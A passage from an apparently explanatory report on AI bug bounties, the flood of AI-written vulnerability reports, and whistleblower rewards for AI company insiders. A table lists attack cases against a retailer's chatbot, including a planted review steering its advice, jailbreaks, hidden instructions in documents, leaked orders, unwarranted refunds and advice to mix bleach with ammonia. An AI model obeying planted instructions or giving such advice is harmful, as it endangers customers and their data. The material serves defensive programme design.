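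The last of these shows that a company cannot, on its own, protect researchers from every legal claim. *Safe Harbor*, a set of standard terms that companies can adopt, covers only claims that the company controls. Even if Anthropic had approved every step, its suppliers could still have objected. Cathedral says it notified the suppliers, and Anthropic switched off the affected software until they confirmed the fix. There is no known lawsuit.

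Attackers can exploit suppliers' software as well as a company's own, so a bounty that leaves out suppliers will miss some of the easiest ways in. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's request and said that Cathedral had found a significant problem. He said Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, though many companies have the same difficulty. Anthropic's bounty gives little reason to look for such problems, because under the May 2026 policy, a flaw that a supplier fixes with Anthropic's coordination earns $100, at Anthropic's discretion.

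Both companies have an interest in how people see the episode. Anthropic wants customers to trust it with their data, and Cathedral sells security tools and gained a lot of publicity. A week after the dispute became public, OpenAI announced that Cathedral would test its defences alongside its own staff. In an arrangement like that, the company and the testers can agree in advance which systems and suppliers the testers may touch, how much data they may read and who may see the report. It also limits testing to people the company has chosen, whereas a public bounty can attract someone the company has never heard of.

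### A bounty for a small deployer

The home-goods retailer has less to offer than OpenAI, and it doesn't control the model behind its chatbot. It can still pay people who report flaws in what it built around the model: the chatbot's instructions, the product pages and reviews the chatbot reads, and the chatbot's access to orders and refunds.

| Finding | Who can fix it | What the retailer should do |
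|---|---|---|
| The chatbot shows one customer another's order | Retailer | Pay its highest reward |
| The chatbot issues refunds it should not | Retailer, by limiting what it can do | Pay |
| A planted review changes the chatbot's advice | Mostly the retailer, by restricting what the chatbot reads | Pay, and tell the developer if the technique works more widely |
| The chatbot recommends mixing bleach with an ammonia-based cleaner | Retailer can block the topic, developer can improve the model | Pay a fixed amount, block the topic and send the conversation to the developer |
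| A jailbreak works on the model without the retailer's instructions | Developer | Pass it on privately |
| A fault on the developer's servers exposes conversations | Developer | Stop the test and pass it on at once |

Staff can check whether the flaw comes from the model or from the retailer's instructions and data by asking the same version of the model the same question without them. They should ask several times, because one safe answer proves little. If the dangerous answer still appears, they should report it to the developer.

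The retailer should find out where to send reports before it opens the bounty. Anthropic, for example, has one public form for security flaws and another for universal jailbreaks related to biological threats. The bath advice fits neither form, but Anthropic also accepts reports of other safety problems by email.

Permission is harder to arrange because every question to the retailer's chatbot also goes to the developer's model. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a template that companies can adopt, protects tests only on AI systems the company owns or controls and cannot authorise tests on anyone else's. A researcher could therefore follow the retailer's rules and still break the developer's. The retailer should get written permission from the developer and quote it in the bounty rules. It should also give researchers a copy of the chatbot with invented customers and orders,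 so that a successful attack exposes no real customer's data.

The retailer can pay for reports of bad advice if it makes the test narrow enough, as the biological bounties do. It could publish the safety labels of 50 dangerous products and offer $250 for any ordinary customer question that makes the chatbot contradict one of them in at least three of 20 fresh conversations. That 15% threshold is far below 50%, but staff can still check a report in an hour. The retailer should pay only once per product and kind of mistake, or people will submit the same question in many different wordings. To find uneven treatment, it could hold a one-week contest, as Twitter did, to test whether the chatbot's Spanish answers are less safe than its English ones. This would cover customers who are harmed but do not complain.

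A first-year budget might be $10,000, enough for 20 of these $250 awards and five security awards of $1,000. Staff time could cost as much again. Checking 200 reports at an hour each would take one person five weeks, and most of the reports will probably earn nothing. The retailer could start by inviting 20 researchers, then open the bounty to everyone once it knows how many reports its staff can handle. It should also pay for good reports that it can only forward to the developer. Otherwise, a researcher who finds that the bath advice comes from the model has little reason to tell the retailer that is giving it to customers.

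## Bounty programmes flooded with AI-written reports

The retailer's first-year budget assumed 200 reports, each taking an hour to check. In 2026, AI tools made bug reports so easy to write that much larger programmes could not keep up. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* reports that submissions to Bugcrowd, which handles OpenAI's bounty reports, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March. Most were false or of low quality. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, paused its bounty in April. Payments also stopped at the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that rewards people who find flaws in open-source software (code that anyone can read and reuse, often maintained by volunteers).

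Two problems led to these decisions. Some reports are false, and staff waste time disproving them. Others are true but arrive faster than anyone can fix the flaws they describe. Filtering out false reports does little to solve the second problem.

### GitHub, Google and curl change their rules

GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, began by asking for better reports. In *Raising the bar*, it welcomed the use of AI tools but required a working proof of concept. Reporting an issue on GitHub's list of exclusions may now lower a researcher's reputation score. One exclusion covers cases where a user gives an AI tool a document containing hidden instructions, which GitHub generally considers the user's responsibility.

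In July GitHub split the bounty in two. The terms in GitHub's *Next chapter* (2026) apply to reports made from 27 July.

| Severity | Public programme | Invitation-only programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

Researchers qualify for an invitation once they have found one critical flaw, two of high severity, four of medium severity or seven of low severity. People whose record on HackerOne isn't good enough can send up to four reports to the public programme to establish one. GitHub blamed a growing queue of reports, but did not say how many it had received or what share were valid.

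Google's open-source bounty covers software such as the programming language Go and pays between $100 and $31,337. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) describes Google's complaint in March that some reports contained made-up ways to trigger a flaw, while others described real mistakes in code that never runs. Google asked for stronger proof, but on 1 October it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes a statement in which Google blamed a rise in automated submissions and called the "vast majority" invalid, but gave no counts. Google still accepts reports about its software supply chain, such as weaknesses in how it builds and distributes code, and it promised an update on the frozen part in early 2027.

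The curl project makes software that transfers data over the internet and comes with both Windows and macOS. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, reports in *curl bug-bounty stats* that it received 477 reports during the earlier years of its bounty and confirmed 73 of them, about 15%. He says quality fell badly in 2025 as people sent in what he calls AI slop. The project ended the bounty on 1 February 2026.

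In March curl began taking reports through HackerOne again, without paying for them. Stenberg (2026) explains in *High-Quality Chaos* that the false reports had nearly disappeared, but volume was about double the 2025 rate. The share of reports confirmed was back to 15–16%. By May the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes in *The pressure*.

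In etn.se's *New problem*, Stenberg credits the drop in junk reports mostly to better AI tools rather than to the end of payments, because many other projects saw the same improvement. But if false reports had nearly gone by spring, it is odd that Google was still overwhelmed by invalid ones in October. Google's rewards may have kept attracting careless submissions. Curl and Google may also count differently. About 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in 2026 described real bugs that were not security problems, and Google may call such reports invalid.

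### What sorting costs

Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports a month, each takes 45 minutes to check, and 50 are valid. Checking them all takes 750 hours, or 15 staff hours per valid report. If the number of reports triples but the number of valid ones stays at 50, checking takes 2,250 hours, or 45 per valid report. At 150 working hours a month per person, the company needs 15 people instead of five to find the same 50 flaws.

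If the team stays at five people, they can check only a third of the reports. Working in order of arrival, they would find about 17 of the 50 valid flaws that month. The other 33 would wait in a queue that grows by 2,000 reports a month.

Suppose the extra reports are good enough that 15% of the 3,000 are valid, roughly curl's rate. Finding each valid report then takes only five hours, but there are 450 flaws to fix. At eight hours each, the repairs take 3,600 hours a month, up from 400. A manager who tracks only the hours spent finding each valid report would think the problem had gone away.

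### Flaws found faster than anyone fixes them

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to search important software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and lists some of the results in a public ledger. The security company VulnCheck has followed the ledger in two articles, first *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) and then *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026). The November figure for flaws awaiting a fix comes from *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

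| | Early September 2026 | Early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

In two months, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and marked only 15 more as fixed, bringing the total fixed to 217. That is 4.3% of the 5,083 known flaws that are either fixed or waiting. This is a fairer measure than the share of all findings, which is less than 0.6%, because maintainers, the people who look after a project's code, have not heard of most of the flaws. Anthropic reported in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its staff had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates.

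Even that figure probably makes the repairs look slower than they are. At least 2,770 of the 4,866 waiting flaws entered that category after early September, so many maintainers may have had two months or less. Anthropic also did not update the ledger from 22 May until around the start of September, so a flaw may be fixed well before the ledger shows it. VulnCheck counts 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Projects often publish a CVE together with the repair, so the ledger may be missing some fixes, though some of those CVEs may concern flaws that were never in it. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger also excludes flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and fix in their own products.

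The ledger's totals are also a poor measure of how much danger remains. In November Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and four were not problems at all. Anthropic puts its true-positive rate at 94.2%. If that counts any report of a real bug, curl's result was close, at 41 out of 45, or 91%. But only 11% were vulnerabilities, and the maintainers had to check every report to find out which.

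They can't safely ignore the scanner, though, because it had also led an Anthropic researcher to one of curl's worst flaws in years. In rare conditions, the flaw could let a malicious server run code on a user's computer. The project brought its next release forward by a few weeks to fix it.

Stenberg says the maintainers are close to their limit. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that more volunteers can help assess and fix them. Attackers can read these reports before a fix is out, and Stenberg accepts this risk only for less serious flaws.

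### Filters and the people they shut out

**Entry by reputation.** GitHub's version limits how much time a careless newcomer can waste, and four reports are enough for somebody with one real finding. But it relies on each person having one account, since someone who opens 500 could send 2,000 reports. It also favours people who already use HackerOne. A pharmacist who notices that a chatbot gets drug doses wrong has no record there. A newcomer who finds a critical flaw in GitHub earns at most a third of what an invited researcher would, unless GitHub adds a bonus.

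**A deposit returned for valid reports.** A deposit makes people pay for wasting staff time, and it can be small. In the illustration's flooded month, one report in 60 is valid. With the retailer's $250 award, the average report earns its sender about $4.17, so a $5 deposit would make mass submission lose money. A researcher who is right half the time would still make an average of $122.50 per report. Large awards are harder to protect. For a $30,000 award, the deposit would have to exceed $500 to have the same effect, which would exclude most students and many researchers in poorer countries. Even $5 shuts out people without a suitable bank card, and anyone who doesn't trust the company to judge fairly. The company should give forfeited deposits to charity so it gains nothing by rejecting reports. It should also return the deposit for an honest mistake or a useful bug that turns out not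 to be a vulnerability.

**Requiring a working proof** is the best filter against invented flaws, because staff can run the proof instead of assessing a long explanation. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reports that Google began asking for evidence such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, its service for testing open-source code with unusual inputs. But Stenberg says that producing a proof, once a complicated part of a researcher's work, now takes "a prompt or two". Many of the 45 reports to curl came with working demonstrations, and most of them still described harmless bugs. A strict rule also shuts out people who notice a real problem but cannot repeat it safely, such as a customer who has briefly seen somebody else's order. It would exclude most people who report bad chatbot advice if the dangerous answer appears only once in 50 attempts.

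**Automated first checks.** Software can run a proof in an isolated copy of the product, look for duplicates and compare a report with the list of exclusions. Suppose it removes 80% of the false reports in the flooded month but also rejects 10% of the valid ones. Staff would then read 635 reports instead of 3,000 and spend about 10.6 hours per valid report, less than before the flood. But five real flaws would never reach a person, and a random check of 100 of the 2,365 rejected reports would probably miss all five. It is better to test the software first on old reports whose outcome is known. Wrong rejections are most likely for people whose reports look unusual, such as those who write in another language or describe a new kind of flaw. People should continue to judge severity, since Stenberg finds AI models still bad at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug.

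**Paying for fixes** is the only one of the five remedies that adds to the capacity for repairs. Google is directing researchers to its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements to its open-source projects. But AI also makes it easy to produce poor fixes. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious vulnerabilities. The models seldom closed every route of attack without also changing how the program behaved. Newer models may do better, but a company should still pay only once a maintainer has accepted the fix, and should pay the maintainer for the review. The Internet Bug Bounty set a useful precedent by giving the curl project 20% of the money for each award.

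Paying only for fixes shuts out people who can find a flaw but not repair it. With a commercial chatbot, that means nearly all outsiders, because they cannot see or change the code. A retailer could instead spend part of its bounty budget on its own engineers' time. If it has $10,000 for awards and nobody free to make repairs, it would do better to offer $5,000 in awards and spend the rest on fixing the flaws people report.

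### Channels that offer no money

Ending payments did not reduce the number of reports to curl. Node.js, a widely used system for running web applications, has also kept its channel open without rewards, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. People may send reports to gain public credit, build a career or make the software safer. A company that opens an unpaid channel for security researchers should therefore expect AI-written reports too.

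Ordinary customers have fewer of these motives. Complaining about a home-goods chatbot won't build a reputation in security, and inventing an injury that matches a shop's records is much harder than running a scanner on open-source code. But some people will want refunds, and an organised campaign could use AI to write thousands of complaints. It is unclear how often this happens to companies that deploy chatbots, so the retailer should measure it before making complaints harder to file.

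Repeated reports are also more useful in a customer channel than in a bounty programme. Once one researcher has reported a vulnerability, another 299 reports of it add little, but complaints from 300 customers who received the same dangerous cleaning advice show how far the advice has spread and whom the retailer needs to warn. Software should group these complaints for staff without deleting them.

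Of the bounty filters, only automated sorting suits a customer who has been hurt. She has no reputation score, and she should not have to pay a deposit or reproduce the accident to prove it happened. Staff can check her complaint against the chat logs instead. The retailer can limit how many routine complaints one account sends in a day, but any complaint that mentions an injury should go straight to a person. The retailer should not reject a complaint because AI helped to write it, since someone who is ill or writing in a second language may need that help. Bounty reports should go into a separate queue so that a flood of them can't delay injury complaints.

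The retailer also should not copy curl's most drastic measure, which was to close its reporting channel for all of July 2026 so that the maintainers could recover. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* and other posts from that summer and autumn, called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He expected a backlog when the channel reopened, but only seven reports arrived in the first week, one of them a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*. One week is little to go on, but it suggests that many people who would have reported something in July did not come back in August. That was a relief for curl's tired volunteers, but the people who don't come back to the retailer could include a customer who knows that the chatbot's advice is dangerous.

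## Cash awards for insiders: the SEC programme as a model for AI

Customers and bounty hunters report what they can see from outside, but an employee may know that managers have read forty complaints about a chatbot and kept it running. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws that protect investors, pays people for this kind of inside knowledge through a programme that Congress created in 2010, after the financial crisis. The SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion by September 2024, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), and has awarded about $218 million since.

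### From a tip to a payment

To qualify for an award, a whistleblower must give the SEC original information, from their own knowledge or analysis, before the SEC asks for it. The information must lead to a successful case with more than $1 million in sanctions. The SEC then pays 10 to 30% of the money it collects. If a case has several whistleblowers, they share that amount.

The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains how officials choose the award percentage. Important information and help with the investigation raise it. Reporting the problem inside the company first can also raise it, but isn't required. Waiting too long to report or taking part in the misconduct lowers it. If a 30% award would probably be $5 million or less, the SEC normally pays the full 30%, unless the whistleblower gave little help or did something wrong.

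If a court orders a company to pay $8 million and the SEC collects $6 million, the award would be at least $600,000 and probably the maximum of $1.8 million. If the company has no money left, the award is worth nothing. In 2025 the SEC granted an award to someone who had explained complicated transactions to its staff and identified key witnesses, but paid nothing because it had not yet collected anything.

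Most tips never lead to an award. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, though two people sent 12,000 of them. That year it granted awards to 48 people and refused 275, so about one in seven of those who received a final decision got an award. Common reasons for refusal were that the SEC's investigators had never used the tip, or that the person had not sent it to the SEC.

### Why awards fell in 2025

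The SEC's fiscal year ends on 30 September. The totals for 2023 to 2025 come from Wang's *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (2026), and the 2026 figures come from WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Awards | People | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
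| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.25 million |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

Lawyers have offered several reasons for the fall to $60 million. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) suggests that the SEC was examining claims more strictly. Outten & Golden (2026), a law firm that represents whistleblowers, points to a 17% cut in the agency's staff and to the new administration's priorities. Stephen Kohn, who chairs the National Whistleblower Center, accuses the SEC of making small awards and refusing others on technicalities.

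A few large cases also make the totals vary widely. In the first quarter of fiscal 2026, the SEC denied all 24 claims it decided, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. By early August, the SEC had awarded $88 million, nearly 90% of it to three people. Wang reported then that the average award was at a historic low, but by the end of September the year's total had almost doubled and the average was well above 2025's.

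The longer-term outlook is worse, because awards are a share of what the SEC collects from companies. The agency obtained orders for $8.2 billion in fiscal 2024. In fiscal 2026 the total was only $1.095 billion (SEC, 2026). Smaller penalties now mean smaller awards in a few years, regardless of the staff's attitude to whistleblowers.

### When an AI company's employee could qualify

The SEC pays for information about breaches of securities law, and a dangerous AI system does not in itself breach that law. An employee of an AI company could qualify for an award if the company lied to investors about such a system. The examples in Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* are violations by a listed or SEC-registered company when it deploys or markets its technology or seeks investors. Private companies that raise money are also subject to the laws against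 securities fraud.

At the home-goods retailer, the employee's chance of an award depends on the manager's false assurance to investors. If the retailer sells shares and the lie mattered to the people buying them, an employee with the emails could have a case. If the manager had told investors nothing about complaints, the employee would probably have no information that the SEC would reward, even though customers would have been in just as much danger.

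The SEC has said it is interested in false claims about AI. In February 2025 it set up a unit that covers fraud involving new technologies, and its inspectors check whether financial firms describe their use of AI accurately. But by March 2026 the agency had brought only one AI-related fraud case under its current leadership, according to Debevoise, so an AI employee considering an award has very few earlier cases to judge the odds by.

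Congress has not filled the gap. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers no award. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026) describes two other bills, in the Senate and the House, that would copy the SEC's programme for violations of export controls, with the smuggling of AI chips to China as the main target. The SEC's model fits smuggling fairly well, and much better than it fits an unsafe chatbot, because smuggling is already illegal and the fine can grow with the value of the shipment.

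### Thirty famous whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) recommends SEC-style awards for AI whistleblowers, perhaps at a higher percentage than the SEC pays. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields about the person, the employer, the wrongdoing and what happened afterwards.

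| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| At least partly moral motives | At least 87% |
| A grudge | At least 33% |
| Financial motives | 27% |
| Retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harm to the whistleblower's career | 43–57% |
| Fear of retaliation as a deterrent | 43–83% |
| Doubt that anyone would act on the report | 40–83% |

The figures are ranges because some information is missing. For example, the lower figure for retaliation counts only the cases where Beri and Baker found evidence of it, and the upper figure adds the cases where they could not tell whether it happened.

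Most of those who hoped for money also had moral reasons. Beri and Baker found one person who might have been motivated only by money, Harry Markopolos, who warned the SEC about Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme. Moral motives are easy to overstate because few whistleblowers tell journalists that they acted for money. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case and looking at what colleagues who stayed silent stood to lose.

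The analysis could not correct for how people got onto the lists. People who reported a problem and were ignored are unlikely to have a Wikipedia entry, and people who decided that reporting wasn't worth it have none. Well-known cases also involve few anonymous whistleblowers, which probably explains why only 13% of the sample sought anonymity. The sample is also small. Even if the 30 cases had been a random sample of all whistleblowers, finding 8 with financial motives would be compatible with a true share from about 14% to 44%.

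The sample is a poor basis for the argument about rewards in particular. Only four of the 30 people used a legal process that could have paid them, which is too few to compare people who were offered money with people who were not. The lists also leave out people who stayed silent but might have spoken up for money, so the fact that most of the 30 spoke up without any prospect of an award is not evidence against awards.

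Beri and Baker know this, and they base their case for rewards mainly on other research, including a review of experiments and an economic model by Yehonatan Givati. In the model, the best reward is larger when the company gains more by breaking the law and when the whistleblower loses more by reporting it. Both amounts could be very large at a leading AI company. The 30 cases better support the recommendations to protect whistleblowers and to have enough staff to read their tips, because fear of retaliation and doubt that anyone would act came up often.

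### Do rewards bring fraud to light?

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined all reported fraud cases in large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to identify who had exposed each one. Employees, journalists and industry regulators mattered more than the investors, auditors and SEC officials whose job it was to expose fraud.

They then compared industries. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has cheated the government and keep part of what the government recovers. The potential rewards are large in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, and small in most other industries. Employees exposed 41% of the health-care frauds but only 14% of the frauds elsewhere. A gap that large is hard to explain without the rewards, although health care differs from other industries in other ways and nobody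 can count the frauds that stayed hidden.

Awards can also deter fraud that nobody has reported. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis matched successful whistleblower lawsuits with billing records from Medicare, the US health programme for older people. He estimated that $1.9 billion in settlements saved Medicare nearly $19 billion by deterring similar fraud. Patients' health also improved modestly after a case about fraudulent spine surgery. The average lawsuit probably saves less, since these were successful ones. Heemin Lee's research, described in Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?*, compared companies exposed to reward laws and also found that such laws can help deter fraud.

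All of this research concerns fraud, where the evidence is often an invoice or a set of accounts and a court can add up the loss. An engineer who thinks a model is unsafe may have only a disputed test result. The research gives good reason to expect awards to expose AI companies that lie about their tests, but it provides much less evidence about how awards would work when people honestly disagree about risk.

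### Can payment weaken the moral motive?

If most whistleblowers act partly from conscience, offering them money might backfire. Someone who would have reported a danger because it was the right thing to do may hesitate if colleagues will think she did it for the money. Psychologists call this motivational crowding.

*The Incentives Matrix* (Feldman and Lobel, 2010) tested how rewards and other legal rules affect reporting, using a series of experimental surveys with a representative panel of more than 2,000 employees. Participants read about illegal behaviour at work and said what they would do. Some were offered a reward for reporting, while others were protected from retaliation, legally required to report, or penalised for staying silent. In some situations, offering a reward made participants less likely to say they would report. Small rewards carried the greatest risk, since they could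 make a moral act feel like a transaction without being large enough to persuade anybody. Money was more useful when the misconduct did not outrage people much.

Those answers were about imaginary situations. In an experiment described in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin (2021) asked 2,040 employees of the Afghan education ministry to report confidentially on their colleagues' attendance. Some were told that absent colleagues could face penalties, and others that the government would never see the reports.

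| | No payment | Payment for reporting an absence |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague could face penalties | 15% reported an absence | 10% |
| Government would not see the report | 6% | 12% |

Paying employees to report doubled reporting when a report would hurt nobody, but reduced it by a third when a report could hurt a colleague. Many of the employees seem to have thought it wrong to earn money from a colleague's punishment.

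Other experiments favour rewards. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) found in a laboratory that rewards significantly increased reporting and did not substantially weaken other motives. The misconduct in the experiment benefited the company at the public's expense, which is closer to an AI company hiding a danger than to a teacher missing work. The prospect of public judgement also discouraged people from reporting when the harm was hard to see. This could deter AI employees, who may have to warn of an accident that has not happened. *Whistleblowing* (Schmolke and Utikal, 2016) found that rewards increased reporting, but so did fining insiders who stayed silent, and even simply instructing them to report.

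A minimum threshold for rewards may discourage or delay reporting. *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* describes an experiment in which, in certain contexts, a reward programme made people less likely to report fraud promptly. ASIS's *Whistleblowing Money v. Motivation* (2018), an article for security managers, discusses the same worry about programmes with a threshold, such as the US tax authority's, which requires at least $2 million to be in dispute. An employee who learns that only large frauds earn a reward may decide that a small one isn't worth reporting, or wait until it grows.

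Together, the experiments suggest that a large award for exposing a company is likely to help, but a token payment for informing on a colleague may do harm. None of them shows how large a payment must be to count as more than a token, and that amount probably differs between a shop assistant and an AI researcher with millions of dollars in shares.

### What an award would be worth in AI

New York's RAISE Act allows a fine of up to $1 million for a large AI developer's first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The SEC doesn't collect these fines, and New York offers insiders no share of them, so the table shows what a new AI programme would pay if it copied the SEC's percentages.

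| Fine collected | Award at 10% | Award at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| $3 million | $300,000 | $900,000 |
| $6.7 million | $670,000 | $2 million |
| $20 million | $2 million | $6 million |

If the programme also copied the SEC's threshold, the first row would be zero. Sanctions must exceed $1 million, and New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is exactly $1 million. An employee who exposed even the worst first violation would receive nothing unless the case included other penalties. An AI programme modelled on the SEC's would therefore need a lower threshold or much larger fines.

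Some employees have far more than $300,000 to lose. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, report that this was vested equity, a stake in the company that he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. His case shows how much an AI researcher may have at stake, but most people who report a problem do not forfeit their shares.

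Still, a $300,000 award would have covered only about 15% of his possible loss. One in seven SEC claimants succeeded in 2025, and at that rate a $300,000 award is worth about $43,000 on average. The real odds are lower, because that rate leaves out all the tips that never led to a successful case. At one-in-seven odds, the award would have to be $14 million to offset a certain loss of $2 million. If the award were 30% of the fine, the fine would have to be about $47 million.

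For a researcher like Kokotajlo, a share of New York's fines might therefore be too small to make up for the risk but large enough for critics to say he spoke out for the money. It would mean more to a content reviewer or a customer-service worker on an ordinary salary. These people may also be the first to notice a rise in complaints, so a modest award could still be useful.

Higher fines would help but would not solve the main problem. Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter in 2024 that many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Legal conduct brings no fine, so a programme that pays insiders up to 30% of the fine would pay nothing for reporting these risks.

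### A fixed fund

An AI programme could instead pay fixed amounts from a fund, whether or not the company pays a fine. The SEC also pays its awards from a fund, which held $319 million in September 2025, but the size of each award depends on the penalty in that case.

In October, the US Justice Department (2026) announced a programme that rewards tips about fraud against the government. It pays whistleblowers $10,000 to $30,000 once prosecutors bring charges, without waiting for the trial, the appeals and the collection of money. They can still receive a larger award later. The programme covers fraud involving health care and government benefits, so a person who reports an unsafe AI model would not qualify.

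The rules of the new programme were unclear from the first day. *Trump announces $25M federal fraud whistleblower program* (Superville, 2026) reports that the White House described payments for tips that lead to a conviction or a significant enforcement action, a later stage than charges. President Trump said the payments would be 1% of the fraud uncovered and that he would settle disputes between claimants himself. People deciding whether to risk their careers by reporting fraud need to know which version is true.

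A fund for AI could be larger without costing the industry much. If ten large developers each paid $2.5 million a year, the fund would have $25 million, the same as the Justice Department's programme and enough for 25 awards of $1 million. Each payment would be less than 0.5% of annual revenue for the large developers that New York's law covers.

The hard part is deciding which reports deserve an award. Under the SEC's system, a court order or a settlement establishes that somebody broke the law. A fund that pays for reports of dangers that break no law would need a panel to judge whether the documents are genuine, how serious the danger is, and whether the company was already dealing with it. Experts disagree on these questions, and the panel would sometimes pay for a false alarm or reject a warning that later proved right. The fund would also attract the same flood of AI-written reports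 that overwhelmed the bug bounties. The SEC can bar anyone who files three frivolous award claims, and the fund would need a similar rule.

Paying in two parts could lower the stakes. The fund could first cover the whistleblower's losses, such as a year or two of salary and any forfeited shares, as soon as the panel found the report honest and well supported. It would add a reward only if the report led a regulator or the company to remove a serious danger. Kokotajlo could then have spoken without losing $2 million, even if the panel had disagreed with him about the risk. Compensation may also be less likely than a prize to weaken the moral motive, though none of the experiments tested this.

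### Rewards from the employer

A deployer could pay its own staff for reporting dangers without waiting for Congress, as some private companies already do for other misconduct. The attraction is speed, since an SEC award comes only after an investigation, a successful case and the collection of money, while the retailer can block its chatbot's cleaning advice an hour after an employee reports it. The company may also want to hear about problems before the government does, because the government rewards whistleblowers too. According to Law360's *Racing Against Whistleblowers Could Cost Companies*, experts think the Justice Department's new payments will push companies to hurry their investigations and report suspected misconduct before a whistleblower does, which could backfire in some cases.

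The evidence that internal payments work is weak. *Protections, not money, can boost internal corporate whistleblowing* (Shipman, 2015) summarises research from North Carolina State and Bucknell universities, which found that strong protection from retaliation encouraged employees to report inside the company. Money did not necessarily do so, or at least not right away. Schmolke and Utikal's result also suggests that a company should first try telling its staff clearly that they must report dangers, which costs nothing.

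Payments also create a conflict of interest, because the company decides whether a danger it is accused of causing is real. A manager who approves an employee's reward may also be admitting that he ignored the problem for months. The retailer could let an outside member of its advisory council decide and pay rewards from a central budget, so that the manager doesn't judge the report or fund the reward.

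Rewards can also tempt employees to hold problems back. Suppose the retailer offers $5,000 for reporting a danger in a live product. An engineer who discovers during testing that the chatbot ignores safety labels earns nothing extra by fixing the fault immediately, but could earn $5,000 by reporting it after launch. A dishonest engineer could write a fault into the chatbot's instructions and have a friend on another team report it. The SEC has a milder version of this problem. In fiscal 2025, it reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay in reporting and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it.

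The retailer could copy those reductions and also refuse to pay people for faults in their own work or their team's. It could pay as much for a danger found before launch as for one found afterwards, and it should check the logs to see when the person reporting a fault first knew about it. These rules make cheating harder, but they exclude many of the people who understand the chatbot best. Those people's reports should count in promotions and pay reviews instead, where a manager can also give credit for a problem that never reached a customer.

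The company must not use a reward to buy silence. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, for example by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A reward that an employee would lose by contacting the SEC would risk breaking this rule. In 2024, as Luskin recounts, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get approval before disclosing information to federal authorities and to give up any whistleblower award. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements. The SEC has recently brought fewer cases under the rule, according to Debevoise, but the firm still advises companies to check every confidentiality and severance agreement against it.

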